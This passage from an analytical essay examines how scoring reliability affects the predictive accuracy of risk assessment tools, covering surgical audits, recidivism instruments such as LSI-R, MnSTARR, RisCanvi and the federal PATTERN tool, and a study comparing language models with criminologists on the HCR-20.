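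The programme also sends auditors to selected hospitals to review charts again. They choose some charts at random and others because they look suspicious, such as one for a patient with five or more risk factors and no recorded complication. If an audit finds more than 5 per cent of a hospital's entries wrong, the programme withholds the hospital's main comparative result and leaves its cases out of the research file. It may also require further training and another audit. Few of the prison and probation agencies described earlier impose a comparable penalty for bad scoring.

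Shiloach, Frencher and colleagues (2010), in *Toward Robust Information*, report the early audits:

| | 2005 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries on which reviewer and auditor disagreed | 3.15% | 1.56% |
| Variables with more than 5% disagreement | 26 | 2 |

The programme grew over the same period, from 121 hospitals in its research file for 2005 and 2006 combined to 211 for 2008. Disagreement fell even though many reviewers must have been new. The auditors also flagged every variable with more than 5 per cent disagreement for extra teaching, and nearly all of them improved.

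Shiloach and colleagues call the training and audits highly effective. They may well be right, but they had no comparison group of untrained reviewers, so experience, clearer definitions or a change in the mix of hospitals could also have reduced disagreement. The user guide puts overall disagreement at about 2 per cent, but that figure combines all audits to date, so it can't show whether scoring has improved since 2008.

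A low average can also hide errors on rare conditions, as with the PSA's accuracy rates. Shiloach and colleagues partly address this by reporting kappas for selected variables from 2007, most of which showed substantial or almost perfect agreement.

Even so, the programme's reviewers can disagree badly on an important input, the procedure code. Xiong, Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Inter-rater reliability of ACS-NSQIP colorectal procedure coding in Canada*, asked 150 reviewers to code simulated reports of bowel operations. The 44 who replied chose between three and six different codes for each case, and agreement ranged from 7 to 62 per cent. Entering the different codes into the SRC changed the predicted risk of serious complications for the same operation by up to 13.7 percentage points. It changed the predicted risk of death by between 0.2 and 6.3 points, and a change at the top of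 that range can move a patient across the 5 per cent threshold.

*Application of Portsmouth modification of physiological and operative severity scoring system*, a study on pancreatic surgery, describes a similar problem with an older calculator. Staff had no standard rule for classing an operation as "major" or "complex major", and the choice can change the predicted outcome dramatically. Both examples concern the operation itself, which a layperson might expect to be the easiest fact to record.

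The SRC was built from the programme's data, but the Arnhem anaesthetists had none of the reviewers' training. Luijken and colleagues studied this kind of mismatch. If the anaesthetists' entries were noisier than the reviewers', the SRC's high risk estimates were probably too high and its low ones too low, as well as varying between anaesthetists.

Audits treat the auditor's answer as correct, but auditors can disagree. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* (2026), three specialists used the same ten-item checklist on the same 117 emergency records to judge whether patients had needed a urinary catheter. One judged 1 catheter inappropriate (0.9 per cent), another 10 (8.5 per cent) and the third 30 (25.6 per cent). Two of the ten items accounted for the disagreement. Replacing the ratings on one of them cut the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest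 from thirty to six. Before a hospital uses audits to correct its staff, it should have two auditors check the same charts and rewrite any item on which they disagree.

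## Studies that link scoring quality to predictive validity

According to measurement theory, poor scoring lowers a typical tool's AUC by a few hundredths, and the field studies suggest that many agencies score badly enough to lose that much. To test this, researchers have to record how well staff scored, follow the people who were scored, and check whether better scoring went with better prediction. Duwe and Rocque (2017), in *Effects of Automating Recidivism Risk Assessment on Reliability*, knew of no earlier research on reoffending that focused on this link. An older study came close by comparing agencies that trained their staff with agencies that didn't.

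### Trained and untrained agencies

Flores, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2006), in *Predicting Outcome With the Level of Service Inventory-Revisited*, followed 2,030 people on probation for felonies in nine residential facilities in a large Midwestern state. Courts had sent them there instead of to prison. Staff had scored all of them with the LSI-R, and the researchers checked the state's prison database to see who later went to prison.

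Across all nine facilities, people with higher scores were more likely to go to prison, but the relationship was fairly weak. It was about as strong as in earlier validation studies among agencies whose staff had formal LSI-R training, and weaker among agencies with untrained staff. The relationship was also much stronger in agencies that had used the tool for more than three years before the researchers drew their sample. Flores and colleagues suggest that an agency needs time to train its staff and then to make sure they score properly.

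Even the stronger relationship was probably modest. *A Comparison of Risk Assessment Instruments in Juvenile Justice* (Baird, Healy and colleagues, 2013) reports that a meta-analysis pooling 22 validation studies found an average correlation of 0.24 between LSI scores and reoffending. If half the people reoffend and scores are normally distributed, that correlation corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64.

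Random scoring error lowers a correlation, multiplying it by the square root of the reliability. If trained staff score with a reliability of 0.8 and get a correlation of 0.24, untrained staff with a reliability of only 0.5 would get 0.19. With about 1,000 people in each group, chance can move the difference between two correlations by 0.09 in either direction, so a study of this size would usually miss a true difference of 0.05. If the difference was as large as Flores and colleagues' wording suggests, either the untrained staff scored very badly or the agencies also differed in some other way.

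The agencies could easily have differed in other ways, because nobody assigned them to training at random. An agency that pays for training may also keep better files, have lower staff turnover, or hold a wider mix of people, which makes any tool look better. Training and years of use probably went together, and nine facilities are too few to separate their effects. Although the study has 2,030 people, a comparison of agencies has only nine cases, so one unusual facility could change the result.

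Using imprisonment as the outcome raises another problem, because it depends partly on what staff and judges do. An agency that trusts its scores may watch high scorers more closely, catch more of their violations and ask a court to imprison them. The scores would then predict prison well partly because staff acted on them. Effective treatment would make the scores look less predictive by keeping some high scorers out of prison.

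Flores and colleagues' results, which come from real cases and outcomes, are what one would expect if training improves prediction. But the researchers compared agencies by training and years of use rather than by how consistently staff scored, so better scoring is the most natural explanation for the results but not an established one.

### Caseworkers against a computer

In 2013 the Minnesota Department of Corrections began using its own tool, the Minnesota Screening Tool Assessing Recidivism Risk (MnSTARR), which prison caseworkers filled in by hand. Duwe and Rocque compared the caseworkers' scores for people who left prison in 2014 with scores from an automated process. They tested which scores better predicted four kinds of reoffending, for men and women separately.

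The ICCs between the two sets of scores ran from 0.81 to 0.94, which is excellent by the usual rule of thumb. *The Development, Validity, and Reliability of the Minnesota Screening Tool*, Duwe's earlier test of the tool, reported similar ICCs of 0.79 to 0.86 for men and 0.81 to 0.96 for women. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, the automated scores still predicted significantly better on discrimination, calibration and accuracy (here, the share of people the tool classifies correctly).

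These ICCs compare a caseworker with a computer, not two caseworkers with each other. If the computer makes no errors, all the disagreement comes from the caseworker, and two caseworkers, each with errors of their own, would agree less. In that case:

ICC between two caseworkers = ICC with the computer / (2 − ICC with the computer)

| ICC between caseworker and computer | ICC between two caseworkers, if the computer makes no errors |
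|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 0.60 | 0.43 |

The second column is a lower limit on how well the caseworkers scored, because some of their disagreement with the computer may come from mistakes in the databases.

Duwe and Rocque then divided the men's assessments into fifths by level of agreement. The hand-scored forms predicted less well as agreement fell. Where the ICC was between 0.60 and 0.74, a range usually rated good, their AUC was 0.05 lower than that of the automated scores.

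This is close to what theory predicts. For a tool that reaches an AUC of 0.75 with perfect scoring, the lower limits in the table imply a loss of 0.05 to 0.08, and errors in the databases would narrow the gap.

Part of this pattern is mathematically guaranteed, though. If a caseworker and a computer give everyone the same score, both sets of scores must predict equally well, so one set can predict better only if some scores differ. The computer's scores usually predicted better, which is informative because the math doesn't guarantee it.

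One reason the comparison may have favoured the computer is that the tool's developers worked out its weights from data on 12,475 people who left prison between 2003 and 2006. The tool came into use in 2013, so no caseworker had scored those people with it, and their data must have come from existing records. Automated scoring therefore resembled the conditions in which the tool was built, which Luijken and colleagues' simulations suggest would help its calibration in particular.

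The automated scores would have another advantage if they came from the same criminal records as the reoffending data. If a database fails to link a man to his record, perhaps because his name is misspelt, it will show no past convictions and no new ones. He will then get a low automated score and appear not to have reoffended. A caseworker who reads his paper file would give him a higher and more accurate score, but that score would count as a mistake in the study.

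### A thousand extra errors

Minnesota releases about 8,000 people from prison each year, and Duwe and Rocque estimated that a hand-scored tool with an ICC between 0.60 and 0.74 would misclassify over 1,000 more of them than an automated one. A person is misclassified if the tool predicts that they will reoffend and they don't, or the reverse, usually with a predicted probability of 50 per cent as the cutoff. The estimate is a projection for a less reliable tool than the MnSTARR, whose caseworkers scored more consistently overall.

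The estimate also looks high for an AUC loss of 0.05. If scores are normally distributed, half the people reoffend and the agency uses the best cut-off, a tool classifies about 68 per cent of people correctly at an AUC of 0.75 and about 64 per cent at 0.70. The difference is roughly 300 extra errors among 8,000 people. Poor calibration could add more, because 50 per cent is no longer the best cut-off when the probabilities are wrong, but it is doubtful that it could add another 700. The Bureau's brief gives the total but not the calculation.

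Duwe and Rocque compared this figure with the effect of changing the statistical method. In earlier work with KiDeuk Kim, Duwe had found that Burgess scoring, which gives one point for each risk factor and adds them up, was the worst method and a machine-learning algorithm was the best. Moving from the worst to the best would also prevent about 1,000 errors a year. The Bureau's brief adds the two figures and concludes that a fully automated tool with a good algorithm could avoid at least 2,000 errors, equal to a quarter of all releases. This sum assumes that the two improvements don't overlap, which can't be confirmed from separate studies.

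On the strength of the AUC loss, Duwe and Rocque proposed stricter labels for the ICC:

| ICC | Usual label | Duwe and Rocque's label | Field results in this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | Excellent | Excellent | |
| 0.85–0.94 | Excellent | Good | |
| 0.75–0.84 | Excellent | Adequate | Static-99 in commitment cases, 0.78 |
| 0.60–0.74 | Good | Poor | LSI-R in a correctional agency, 0.65; PCL-R in commitment cases, 0.60 |
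| 0.40–0.59 | Adequate | Poor | START:AV in a Dutch secure home, 0.42 and 0.54 |
| Below 0.40 | Inadequate | Poor | |

Under these labels, most of the field results in earlier sections would count as poor. There are good reasons to want a stricter standard, since two raters with an ICC of 0.83 can still place one person in five on different sides of a cut-off. But the evidence for these particular boundaries is limited, because it comes from one tool in one state and measures agreement between people and a computer. If the computer made few errors, the group with an ICC of 0.60 to 0.74 would have had an ICC of about 0.43 to 0.59 between two caseworkers. In an ordinary study with two human raters, the AUC loss of 0.05 would then correspond to that lower range, and this evidence would not justify calling a tool with an ICC of 0.70 poor.

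Duwe and Rocque also calculated the return on automating the tool. For every dollar the department spent, they expected at least $4.35 back within the first year and as much as $21.74 after the fifth. The Bureau puts the total at $2.8 million, which implies a cost of roughly $130,000. The benefits are the hours caseworkers no longer spend filling in forms and can use for other work. Duwe and Rocque point out that the calculation puts no value on better predictions, so it would hold even if the automated scores predicted no better than manual ones.

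Training isn't necessarily more expensive than automation at the start. In Baird and colleagues' survey of costs, Virginia paid $200 for each person it trained in its youth assessment tool. It had about 500 users, so training them all would cost about $100,000, plus materials and the officers' time. But Virginia would have to pay again for each new recruit and each refresher course, and its staff would still spend an average of 97 minutes on every assessment.

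### The replies to Duwe and Rocque

The journal published the paper with an editorial introduction and replies. In the introduction, *Automating Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Land (2017) noted that Duwe and Rocque attributed the high ICCs to the tool's mostly objective items. If hand-scoring reduces predictive validity on a form that caseworkers complete mainly from records, it could reduce validity more on one that depends on interviews.

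In *Automating Risk Assessment Instruments and Reliability*, Cohen (2017) agreed that researchers had neglected reliability while they concentrated on predictive power. He wrote the paper at the Administrative Office of the US Courts, which runs the federal PCRA.

The most substantial objection concerned what an agency loses by keeping only items that a computer can fill in. Wormith (2017), in *Automated Offender Risk Assessment*, cited a 1996 meta-analysis in which criminogenic needs, the dynamic items linked to crime, predicted reoffending on average at least as well as static items, though they are harder to score.

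Scoring error can hide which items predict best. Suppose that static items and needs items both separate reoffenders from others by half a standard deviation, and that staff score the static items with a reliability of 0.9 and the needs items with a reliability of 0.6. Without scoring error, the separation would be 0.53 standard deviations for the static items and 0.65 for the needs items. The needs items would be the better predictors, but staff would have to score them more reliably to gain that advantage.

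Evidence from particular agencies is less favourable to the longer tools. The Bureau lists James Austin and colleagues' 2003 study of the LSI-R in Pennsylvania among those that found relatively low reliability. Baird and colleagues report that the study also found that eight of the tool's 54 items separated people by risk far better than the full scale did. If Austin's team picked the eight because they predicted well in that same sample, some of the advantage was luck. Any real advantage would mean that many of the other 46 items added more noise than information, at least as Pennsylvania's staff scored them.

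Both sides had an interest in the answer. Wormith disclosed that he received royalties from the LS/CMI, a hand-scored tool, and Duwe was research director of the department that had developed the MnSTARR.

Duwe and Rocque called their findings "somewhat preliminary" and did not know whether they would hold in other prison systems. Minnesota can no longer easily repeat the test because it switched to a fully automated version in November 2016, so caseworkers no longer produce scores to compare. That version also had about 50 more items and a new statistical method, so a change in its accuracy would not show the effect of scoring alone. Zach Hamilton Consulting's *Minnesota Screening Tool Assessing Recidivism Risk (MnSTARR) 3.0 Revalidation* (2025), which the department commissioned, tested the current version on 30,141 people who left prison between 2017 and 2021. It reports moderate to strong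 prediction of new felony and violent convictions. This is good evidence that a tool can work without human scorers, but it does not show that the tool predicts better than it would with well-trained scorers.

### Comparing one study with another

If scoring quality matters, studies with more reliable scores should, on average, find better prediction. Two versions of a meta-analysis tested this for tools used with people convicted of sexual offences, and their results conflict.

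Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2007), in *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders*, collected 577 findings from 79 samples. In every study, whoever scored the cases did not know who had reoffended, which rules out one source of differential error. The original researchers had reported an ICC for 133 of the findings. Across these, the correlation between the ICC and predictive accuracy was 0.08, which was not statistically significant. For the Static-99, it was 0.04 across eight findings. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon had expected a clear relationship, but concluded that the usual variation in reliability has relatively little influence on accuracy.

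De Beuf and colleagues report that the 2009 version, by contrast, found significantly smaller effects in studies with lower reliability. They cite this result as a reason to expect tools to predict less well in the field.

The earlier result is weaker evidence against a link than it seems. The ICCs averaged 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.08, because researchers who report reliability have usually worked to make it high. If a tool separates reoffenders from others by 0.70 standard deviations at an ICC of 0.87, the theory predicts a separation of about 0.67 at an ICC of 0.79 and 0.73 at 0.95. These ICCs are one standard deviation below and above the average, yet the predicted separations differ by only 0.06.

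Other differences between the studies were much larger. The Static-99 separated the two groups by 0.94 standard deviations in British studies, 0.69 in American ones and 0.58 in Canadian ones, which correspond to AUCs of about 0.75, 0.69 and 0.66. The separation was also larger in studies that followed everyone for the same length of time (0.81) than in those that didn't (0.65). The eight Static-99 findings could not have shown an effect of 0.06 among differences this large.

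The British results suggest that the quality of the records may matter more than agreement between raters. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon point out that the United Kingdom has long kept comprehensive national criminal records, which should make both the scores and the reoffending data more accurate, but the meta-analysis did not measure the quality of the information behind the ratings.

Even if the 2009 result is right, it comes from comparing studies that differ in many ways. Research teams that score reliably probably also trace outcomes carefully, and either habit could produce larger effects.

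### Ten juvenile justice agencies

Baird and colleagues measured reliability and prediction in the same ten American juvenile justice agencies, which used a variety of risk tools. The US Justice Department funded the project. To test reliability, the researchers had staff at each agency read the files of ten young people, watch a recorded interview with each, and score them with the agency's own tool. Between 5 and 69 staff took part at each site, and most sites had at least 25. To test prediction, the researchers checked for new offences among a separate group of young people on probation or newly released from custody, in most places over twelve months.

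Most tools had high percent agreement on the risk level. On the stricter tests, only five of the ten agencies reached high agreement with an expert's scores, five had an ICC of 0.80 or more, and three had a kappa above 0.6. Only the Arizona courts' own tool, the tool in California's Solano County, and Virginia's Youth Assessment and Screening Instrument (YASI) did well on every measure. As in other studies, staff agreed more on past offences than on attitudes.

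The report gives both assessor agreement and predictive validity for the five tools designed for use in more than one place. The re-adjudication rate is the share of young people whom a court found responsible for a new offence.

| Tool and place | Agreement on risk level | AUC | Re-adjudication rate: low, moderate, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juvenile Sanctions Center tool (Solano County) | 92% | 0.68 | 19%, 48%, 64% |
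| YASI (Virginia) | 85% | 0.68 | 11%, 27%, 42% |
| Comprehensive Risk and Needs assessment (Georgia) | 92% | 0.64 | 26%, 47%, 47% |
| Positive Achievement Change Tool (Florida) | 77% | 0.58 for legal history, 0.52 for social history | 30%, 44%, 52% |
| Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (Nebraska) | 79% | 0.55 | 18%, 23%, 25% |

The tools with more agreement mostly had higher AUCs. The correlation across the five tools is about 0.78 if Florida's legal history scale is used. But with only five pairs, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 12 per cent of the time. The tools also differ in their items, weights and populations, any of which could explain why one predicts better than another.

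Georgia's tool shows how misleading a single agreement figure can be. Agreement on the risk level was 92 per cent, the same as in Solano County, but the software filled in the two items that matter most, age at first adjudication and number of prior adjudications. On the fifty or so items that staff scored, agreement ranged from 21 to 95 per cent. Despite the high agreement on risk level, young people rated high risk were no more likely to reoffend than those rated moderate.

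In Virginia, re-adjudication rates after a year differed by 14 percentage points between moderate-risk and high-risk YASI cases, compared with only 3.7 points in an earlier New York study. Virginia was still introducing the tool, and staff in the study counties had recently trained in it. Baird and colleagues suggest that the good result may be a "halo" effect that often follows a change, and that Virginia's figures may drift towards those in New York and Florida.

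Flores and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite about the LSI-R, which predicted better in agencies that had used it for over three years. Both findings could be right if an agency's scoring improves while it keeps training and checking its staff and declines once it stops. But neither team followed one agency over time, and the results may differ because New York and Virginia had different young people or different courts. Virginia could test this by comparing the AUC for each year's assessments since it introduced the tool.

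Some members of the project's advisory board, which included developers of the commercial tools, judged the tools mainly by their AUCs and saw little difference in predictive power. Baird and colleagues replied that staff act on risk levels, so tools should be judged by how much reoffending rates differ between those levels. On either view, the study shows that reliable tools often predicted well in these agencies. It doesn't show how one tool's predictions would change if its assessors improved.

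### Changing the assessor or changing the model

Newer work from Catalonia offers a comparison with Duwe and Rocque's claim that scoring matters about as much as the statistical method. Since 2009, prisons there have used RisCanvi, which predicts reoffending from 43 items, 20 static and 23 dynamic. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines how much a prisoner's prediction depends on which of many equally good models the prison happens to choose.

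One study built a dataset of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 and generated 78 simple scoring models, all with nearly the same accuracy on past cases. It then applied each model to the 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same person the same yes-or-no prediction 91 per cent of the time, and nearly 70 per cent of people got the same prediction from all 78. The models weighted the items quite differently, but their predictions differed mainly for people close to the cut-off.

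For comparison, suppose that two assessors score the same person with one fixed model. If scores are normal and the cut-off is near the middle, which roughly fits these models since they flag a little over half of people, the chance that the two predictions match depends only on the ICC:

chance of the same prediction = 1/2 + arcsin(ICC) / π

| What changes | Chance that the prediction changes |
|---|---|
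| The model, among 78 similar ones | 9% |
| The assessor, with an ICC of 0.95 | 10% |
| The assessor, with an ICC of 0.90 | 14% |
| The assessor, with an ICC of 0.75 | 23% |
| The assessor, with an ICC of 0.60 | 30% |

At the levels of agreement common in the field, the prediction for a prisoner would depend much more on who filled in the form than on which of the good models processed it. The assessor figures come from a formula; Singh and Castillo did not measure agreement among RisCanvi's staff. All 78 models used the same staff-entered answers, so any scoring error affected every model.

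This is compatible with Duwe and Rocque's results, because they compared the best statistical method with the worst, and replacing a poor model can matter a great deal. Among the 2019 releases, the current version of RisCanvi missed 84 per cent of the people who reoffended, while the researchers' basic scoring models missed about 17 per cent. The new models also wrongly flagged 43 per cent of those who did not reoffend, compared with 5 per cent for the current version. Accuracy averaged across the two groups was 55 per cent for the current version and 70 per cent for the new models. An agency with a bad model should probably replace it before trying to improve its assessors' scoring. Once it has a good model, it will gain more consistency by improving the scoring than by choosing between models of similar quality.

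Scoring error and model choice are also likely to affect the same people, since a small change in either can change the result for someone near the cut-off. Catalonia could measure both effects by having a second staff member score a few hundred prisoners and then running all 78 models on each set of answers.

### What a randomised test would take

None of the studies described so far randomly assigned staff to scorer training and then checked how well their scores predicted what people later did. Murrie and colleagues randomly assigned experts to opposing sides, but had no outcomes to compare with the scores. Flores and colleagues did have outcome data, but the agencies in their study had made their own decisions about training.

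Such a trial would have to be large, because even a big improvement in scoring would raise the AUC of a typical tool only from about 0.70 to 0.74. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 2,500 people in each arm even if half of them reoffended, and about 3,400 if 30 per cent did. It would need still more because each officer scores many people and tends to repeat the same mistakes. A state the size of Minnesota releases enough people in a year, but researchers would then have to wait to see who reoffended.

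An agency could get part of the answer faster from old cases. Experts would rescore several hundred forms from a few years ago without seeing who had reoffended, and the agency would compare how well the original scores and the experts' scores predicted reoffending. Because both sets of scores describe the same people, this design needs far fewer people than a trial. The comparison would show how much predictive accuracy the agency loses through poor scoring, which is the most that training could recover. If the experts' scores predicted no better than the officers' did, the agency could spend its money on better records or a better model instead.

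## Taking the assessor out: automated scoring and language models

An agency can also stop asking staff to score. A computer can fill in a tool's items from existing records, or a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can read the case file and rate it. A computer that follows fixed rules always gives the same record the same score, which no group of assessors described so far has done. But it also repeats any mistakes in the record or its own code.

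### Fifteen items and no interview

The federal prisons are a well-documented example. The *First Step Act of 2018* gave the Justice Department 210 days to produce a system that classes every federal prisoner as minimum, low, medium or high risk. The result was PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs). Grant Duwe, whose Minnesota study had found that automated scores predicted better than caseworkers' scores, helped develop it. The Bureau of Prisons began using the tool in January 2020.

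The risk level affects how soon someone can leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, which can move them sooner to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release. Those at minimum or low risk earn 5 more days if their risk has not risen over two assessments in a row. People at medium or high risk must petition the warden before the Bureau will apply their credits.

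The tool has 15 items:

| Subject | Items |
|---|---|
| Age and offences | Age, violent current offence, sexual offence, criminal history points, history of violence, history of escapes |
| Conduct in prison | All incident reports, serious incident reports, time since the last of each, refusal to pay court-ordered debts |
| Programmes | Education, drug treatment, other programmes completed, work programmes completed |

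A clerk could look up all of these items in the files. None of them covers what the prisoner thinks about crime, who their friends are or how they get on with their family.

Leaving these subjects out does not seem to have made PATTERN a weak predictor. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) followed 40,293 people who left federal prison in the 2019 fiscal year and found AUCs of 0.745 to 0.776. The average correlation in studies of the interview-based LSI tools implies a much lower AUC of about 0.64, though the comparison is rough because the populations and outcomes differ. The people in the PATTERN study left prison before the Bureau began using the tool, so the AUCs describe scores that researchers later calculated by computer from the Bureau's data, not scores that case managers produced by hand.

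### Scoring by hand

Congress expected people to do the scoring. The U.S. Code's *Development of risk and needs assessment system* requires staff who use the system to receive initial training, continuing education and periodic updates, and to demonstrate competence, "including interrater reliability, on a biannual basis". "Biannual" normally means twice a year, though people often use it to mean every two years. Under either meaning, the requirement is stricter than California's law for the Static-99R, which requires training but no test. The Attorney General must also audit the Bureau's use of the system every year.

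At first, case managers worked out each PATTERN score from a manual and a scoring sheet and entered the result into SENTRY, the Bureau's case database. The Bureau's researchers then compared the recorded risk levels of everyone in custody on 28 November 2020 with those from a program that simulated PATTERN. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that the two levels differed for more than 20 per cent of people. Outside consultants repeated the analysis and got the same result.

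This is a high rate for a tool made up of the kind of checkable items Duwe and Rocque recommend. Some of the differences may not be mistakes. If the simulator used the records as they stood that day, a birthday or a new incident report since the last assessment could have changed someone's level. Still, the rate suggests that removing interpretive items is not enough to make hand-scoring reliable, because staff also have to find the right entries, apply time limits correctly and add up the points.

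The Bureau could measure how much this reduced predictive accuracy by comparing how well the staff's risk levels and the simulator's predicted rearrest for the same people. Staff scored by hand for about a year and a half, and people who left prison in that period have now been out for more than three years. The comparison would repeat the Minnesota test on a larger and more varied population.

### Errors in the manual and the code

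Some of the mistakes came from the people who designed the tool. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) found three wrong sets of points and one wrong cut-off in the published version, and the Bureau had copied these errors into its manual and scoring sheets. On the scale for violent reoffending by women, for example, the points for criminal history ran from 0 to 20 when they should have run from 0 to 10. Two case managers who followed the manual exactly would have agreed on the wrong score. The Bureau corrected the sheets and reassessed 1,745 people.

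The consultants found a deeper problem in the code that had set the weights. The developers had meant to count completed programmes but had counted participation, treating each day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed programme. They had also measured age and 11 other items at the date of release, whereas staff have to score people at the date of assessment, which may be years earlier. Luijken and colleagues simulated this kind of mismatch, in which a tool's weights are set using one version of an input and the tool is then applied to another.

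When the consultants corrected the data and recalculated, 37 of the 60 weights changed. About 10.9 per cent of men and 9.8 per cent of women moved to a different risk level, and more than 4 per cent of each group crossed the line between low and medium, which affects their credits. Better training for case managers could not have prevented these errors, because they were in the data used to calculate the weights.

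WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win* (2022) reports that about 14,000 people were placed in the wrong risk category. This figure probably counts only the design errors. The review's percentages imply that it covered about 122,000 men. The 10.9 per cent of them affected by design errors would be about 13,300, and the women would bring the total close to 14,000. If so, the figure leaves out staff's hand-scoring mistakes, which seem to have affected about twice as many people.

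The deadline probably contributed. The 2018–19 government shutdown had shortened an already tight schedule, and the independent review started only after the Bureau had been using the tool for several months. Scoring the same few hundred cases with both the new code and the printed sheet before launch would probably have exposed the wrong points, but finding the wrong definitions required someone to read the code.

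### Pressing the button

*Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how staff reassess prisoners. Since August 2021, they have pressed a button, and software has calculated the result from data in SENTRY.

Two case managers who run the automated scoring for the same person on the same day should get the same result, so the law's requirement to demonstrate inter-rater reliability matters less for this part of the system, and the accuracy of the records matters more. GAO judged the data on programme completions, which PATTERN uses, to be generally accurate, but found errors in the data on who was taking part in programmes, had declined or was on a waiting list. In one of the 16 case files GAO reviewed, a prisoner was recorded as joining and completing a programme on the same day, although it normally lasts six to nine months. If PATTERN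 counts such a false completion, the person's score falls.

Refusals matter too, because a prisoner recorded as refusing a recommended programme can stop earning credits. GAO found that staff recorded refusals in different ways, so two prisoners with the same risk score who behaved identically could have different records and therefore different release dates.

The automated process still depends on staff, who told GAO that the system sometimes recorded nothing when they pressed the button. Bureau officials said they had since resolved most of these problems. Of 57,902 people who entered a federal prison between June 2022 and March 2024, about 75 per cent had their first risk assessment within the Bureau's 28-day limit. Late assessments can delay the second consecutive low rating that someone needs for the extra credits. The Bureau had planned for software to reassess everyone monthly from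 September 2023. In December 2025 it said that work would begin only after it replaced SENTRY, which it expected to do in September 2026.

### Guards as assessors

Four of PATTERN's 15 items depend on incident reports, which prison staff may write when they see a prisoner break a rule or reasonably believe that one has done so. In effect, a guard now makes the judgement that a case manager would once have made in an interview. The guard has no training in the tool and may not know that the report will be used in it.

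Suppose two men in different units each break three minor rules in a year. Guards in the first man's unit report every breach, and guards in the second man's unit report one in three. The first man has three reports, which puts him in PATTERN's top category for that item, and the second has one. The software scores both records correctly. To find the difference in reporting, the Bureau would have to compare units, or have two officers watch the same recorded incidents and each decide which ones to report.

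Arrest and conviction records raise the same difficulty, and some evidence suggests that it matters. At the same PATTERN score for general reoffending, Black, Hispanic and Asian people in the 2019 cohort were less likely to be rearrested than White people, so the tool overpredicts their risk relative to White people's. This is consistent with the records exaggerating differences in how the groups behave, but it could also have other causes, such as items that predict less well for some groups.

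The outcome has the same weakness as the inputs, because PATTERN defines general reoffending as a new arrest or a return to federal prison. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the true overprediction is larger than measured. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) reports that lawyers, researchers and advocates urged the department to consider using convictions instead, and to reconsider including several items on disciplinary infractions. The Bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a reconviction measure in 2023, but GAO reports that it is too soon to tell whether the data will be available.

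In April 2022 the Attorney General raised the cut-offs between low and medium risk on the general scales. This made more people eligible for the extra credits, including a larger share of minority prisoners. It did not change the scores or correct the overprediction.

### Three criminologists and three language models

A language model can read a narrative file, so in principle it can score the interpretive items that a database lacks. Farber (2025), in *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, compared models with people using the HCR-20 framework, a widely used tool for judging the risk of violence. The tool has ten items on a person's history, five on their current clinical state and five on managing their future risk. The assessor considers all 20 and then makes an overall judgement.

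Three clinical criminologists took part, each with at least eight years' experience and a current certificate in the tool. The models were the versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini available in September 2024. All six rated the same ten invented cases from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk).

| | Criminologists | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Ratings of 4 or 5 | 30% | 47% |
| ICC for absolute agreement | 0.56 | 0.79 |

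The models also gave more weight to the past than the criminologists did. In one case, a criminologist noted that a man with a history of violence had controlled his impulses much better over the previous six months, while Claude treated the history as a sign that violence was likely to recur. The models recommended intensive treatment more often and gradual return to the community less often.

The difference in agreement is less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest. With only ten cases and three raters, the standard formula gives 95 per cent intervals of roughly 0.2 to 0.85 for the criminologists and 0.5 to 0.95 for the models, much wider than the published 0.41 to 0.69 and 0.68 to 0.86. Some other figures are also puzzling, such as the 15 per cent of the criminologists' 30 ratings reported in the lowest category, which would be four and a half ratings.

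Farber gave the models general instructions on professional judgement but not the HCR-20 manual or any text from it, so the study compares trained users of the tool with models that had only a general idea of it. Giving the models the manual might have raised their agreement further or brought their ratings closer to the criminologists'. The models' makers have since replaced them several times, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a current model would score.

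A better model would still leave open whether its agreement with other models means that it is right. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may well make the same mistakes. Suppose that the variation in ratings has three parts: real differences between cases, errors about a case that all the raters share, and errors that only one rater makes. Then:

ICC = (real variance + shared error) / total variance

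share of variation that is real = real variance / total variance

Shared error raises the first figure and lowers the second. The breakdown below is invented, but it gives the ICCs that Farber found:

| | Criminologists | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences between cases | 56% | 45% |
| Error that all three share | 0% | 34% |
| Error particular to one rater | 44% | 21% |
| ICC | 0.56 | 0.79 |
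| AUC, if perfect scoring gives 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Here the models agree with each other far more than the criminologists do, but predict slightly worse. Giving too much weight to old violence would produce shared error if it raised the ratings of people who had since changed but not the ratings of others. The zero for shared error in the criminologists' column favors them, because people can share errors too.

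The cases were invented, so there are no reoffending outcomes to show which group was more accurate. Farber points out that the criminologists may have been too optimistic about recent improvement. PATTERN's results suggest that change does help predict reoffending to some extent, since people whose risk level fell between their first and last assessments had the lowest reoffending rates. But PATTERN measures change in age, recorded conduct and completed programmes, which may be a better guide than an assessor's impression that someone has improved.

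Rescoring old cases, as suggested earlier for officers' forms, would be the right test here too. Current models would score the same real files as certified assessors, using the manual. Files that name the person would need care, because a model's training data might include news coverage of the case.

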